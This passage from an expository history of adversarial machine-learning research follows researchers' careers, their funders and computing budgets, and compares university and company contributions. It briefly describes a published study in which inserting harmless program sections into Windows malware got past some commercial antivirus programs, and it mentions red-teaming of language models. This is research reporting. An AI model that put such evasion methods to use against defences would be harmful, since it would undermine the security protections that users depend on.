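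In mid-2024 OpenAI gave Mądry a different job. Chief executive Sam Altman said Mądry was working on a "very important research project", according to a Reuters report that ThePrint published as *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*. CNBC's sources said OpenAI had removed him from his post and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, in a report republished by NBC Connecticut. The company told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

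Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the way businesses operate. On 19 October he announced that he was returning. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that AI had since entered "a different regime" of progress. He was to work on the safety problems this raised with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, though Infobae noted that neither man had given him a formal title. OpenAI had disbanded his old team, Preparedness, that summer, according to a Financial Times report cited by CTech. He remained on leave from his professorship, and Money.pl's *"Nikt nie jest przygotowany". Polak wrócił do OpenAI i ostrzega* (2026) still introduced him as an MIT professor on 2 November.

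Mądry's known jobs at OpenAI concerned risk assessment and reasoning, and OpenAI's adversarial training of language models differs a good deal from his MIT group's work on images. His move there therefore doesn't show that PGD training passed from MIT into OpenAI's products.

Some of his younger co-authors also left MIT. Ludwig Schmidt was at Berkeley by 2019, when he worked on training with unlabelled images. Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, who studied the conflict between robustness and accuracy, went to Stanford and later to OpenAI.

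### Carlini leaves Google, Kolter keeps his chair

Nicholas Carlini finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and joined Google Brain. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) called this a "dream job" and said Brain was by far the best place to do research in an open environment. He left in March 2025 to spend a year at Anthropic continuing his research on adversarial machine learning.

Google had merged Brain into DeepMind in the meantime. In *5th March 2025*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2025) attributes Carlini's move partly to frustration with the difficulty of publishing research after the merger. In 2026 Willison relayed a report that Carlini and two senior Anthropic employees were meeting the US Commerce Department about export controls on the company's models. Carlini therefore seems to have stayed beyond the planned year.

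Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, had worked on provable defences, randomised smoothing and fast adversarial training. By November 2025 he was leading OpenAI's safety panel while keeping his university post (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

Battista Biggio stayed in Cagliari and co-founded Pluribus One, a security company that grew out of the university's laboratory. In his October 2025 talk, he still gave his affiliations as the University of Cagliari and sAIfer Lab, a laboratory on the safety and security of AI that Cagliari runs with the University of Genoa. His group has worked on the same problem for two decades, moving from spam and PDFs to Android apps, Windows programs, websites and language models.

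### Who paid for the later research

In the United States, much of the public money came from the military and intelligence agencies, which had helped fund ensemble training and free training. In 2019 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme on the subject called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In 2020 it chose Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead one of the teams.

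By the end of 2021, GARD's participants had released public tools for testing defences. These included a test platform called Armory from the contractor Two Six Technologies, a library of attacks and defences from IBM, a collection of photographs of printed attacks from the non-profit MITRE, and teaching material from Google. The tools addressed poor testing, which was why so many defences had failed in 2018.

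Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave MIT about $1.4 million in 2021 for Mądry's research on robustness. It also made smaller grants to researchers at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Tübingen. The Cagliari group relied partly on regional money from Sardinia in 2013. It later joined ELSA, a European Union-funded network on secure and safe AI that started in 2022.

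Companies supported university researchers mainly through fellowships, such as those Google gave to Schmidt and Nicolas Papernot. The OpenAI Foundation has since promised far more money. In 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The essay does not say how the foundation will divide the money, so the share for robustness may be small.

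Zaremba also wants independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models. If they take this money, they will depend on a foundation tied to one of the companies whose models they assess. University researchers have faced a milder version of this problem. Google helped pay for the MIT group's 2017 paper. Three MIT researchers broke a Google defence a year later, so the funding evidently did not make MIT reluctant to criticise the company. But a fellowship for one student gives a company much less leverage than a grant that keeps an institution running.

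### Computing power and access to large models

The early breakthroughs needed little computing power because most experiments used small classifiers or small images. Google's advantage in 2013 was access to unusual models, such as the billion-weight network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked.

Computing power mattered more once researchers turned to ImageNet. Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins trained his largest network while an intern at Facebook, and the university groups that followed had an incentive to find less expensive methods:

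| ImageNet training | Where | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-step attack, 152 layers | Facebook, with Johns Hopkins | 128 | 52 | about 6,700 |
| Free training, 50 layers | Mostly Maryland | 4 | under 50 | under 200 |
| One-step training with a random start | Carnegie Mellon | 4 | 12 | 48 |

The true savings are smaller than those in the table, because Facebook trained a larger network against much larger changes. Still, a university laboratory could repeat the two smaller runs many times for the price of Facebook's single run.

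The gap became harder to close with language models. OpenAI used far more computation for GPT-Red than the mostly academic R2D2 team used for its method. It could also train its commercial models on the resulting attacks, which nobody outside the company can do because the weights are secret.

Large computing budgets were not exclusive to companies. A US government laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, trained the network that set the CIFAR-10 record in 2024.

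### Freedom to attack other people's work

University researchers broke most of the image defences that failed between 2016 and 2018, and the Cagliari group continued this kind of testing. Biggio describes a 2022 study led by Maura Pintor that looked for signs that an attack had failed for technical reasons. The researchers re-examined several published defences, including distillation, and found faulty versions of PGD in widely used software libraries.

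One of the faults they call "silent success". Suppose a 40-step attack fools the model at step 12, but by step 40 the model classifies the image correctly again. A program that checks only the last image will record a failure even though the attack found an adversarial example, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. The remedy is to keep the best image found at any step.

The group later compared more than 100 attack implementations in about 1,000 configurations, because so many papers claimed that their attack beat all the others. Probably no company would have wanted this as a product, though every developer who tests a model can use the results.

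In a study published in 2021, Luca Demetrio, Biggio and others inserted sections of harmless programs into Windows malware. Their method tried many combinations and kept those that lowered a detector's score, without needing gradients or the detector's weights. They had designed the attack for research detectors, but to their surprise it also got past some commercial antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such programs.

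Company researchers could attack defences too. Carlini did so at Google, where one of his targets was Gmail, and researchers from rival AI companies worked together on the 2025 test of defences for language models. Carlini's departure suggests that an employer that allows such work can still make the results slow or difficult to publish.

### Time without a product, and the release of code

Google gave some researchers a good deal of freedom in the early years. Szegedy could leave his discovery unpublished for about two years, and no product seems to have depended on it. But when Google tried adversarial training for Gmail's detector, a small loss of clean accuracy was enough to rule the method out. At a university, the same result could have started a project on reducing the loss.

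Academic groups are also under pressure to publish, and reviewers at a leading conference had not caught the weak defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018.

Universities and companies both released useful code and models. Researchers from both worked together on CleverHans, and the MIT group published its training code and weights. The Cagliari group offers an open course and free software for testing models and malware detectors. Google's release of its logit-pairing models helped the MIT researchers show more quickly that the defence failed.

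OpenAI was less open about its browser agent Atlas and gave no failure rates for it. It has a reason for some secrecy, because publishing an effective attack on a product in use could harm customers. But outsiders cannot check the defence as MIT checked Google's.

### Counting papers by affiliation

A rough count of twelve landmark papers on spam filters and image classifiers favours universities. The count uses the affiliations the authors gave at the time and treats a paper as joint if it had both university and company authors:

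- **University only (6):** Dalvi and colleagues (2004), the Cagliari evasion attack (2013), Carlini and Wagner's attacks (2016), PGD training (2017), the attack on obfuscated gradients (2018) and AutoAttack (2020).
- **Company only (3):** the fast gradient sign method (2014), the printed adversarial examples (2016) and adversarial training on ImageNet (2016).
- **Joint (3):** Lowd and Meek's good word attacks (2005), the paper by Szegedy and colleagues (2013) and ensemble adversarial training (2017).

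If each joint paper counts as half for each side, the result is 7.5 to 4.5. Half is exactly right for the 2013 paper, because its seven authors divide evenly if Rob Fergus, who listed both a university and a company, counts as half for each. OpenAI, Goodfellow's affiliation in 2016, counts as a company, although it was then a non-profit.

The result depends heavily on which papers one includes:

| Papers counted | University | Company | Joint | Score with joint papers split |
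|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, 2004–2020 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 to 4.5 |
| Only those from 2013–2017 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 to 4 |
| All twelve plus four on language models | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 to 8 |

The four additions are HarmBench, Anthropic's classifiers, Google's work on Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Red. HarmBench counts as joint because its team included researchers from Microsoft and several universities, though a non-profit also played a large part. Adding TRADES, free training and the Carnegie Mellon work on fast training would move the balance back towards universities.

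Author affiliations also don't show some of the help that universities and companies gave each other. The PGD paper counts as purely academic although Google helped fund it, and Google's 2014 paper counts as purely corporate although its experiments used software from the University of Montreal.
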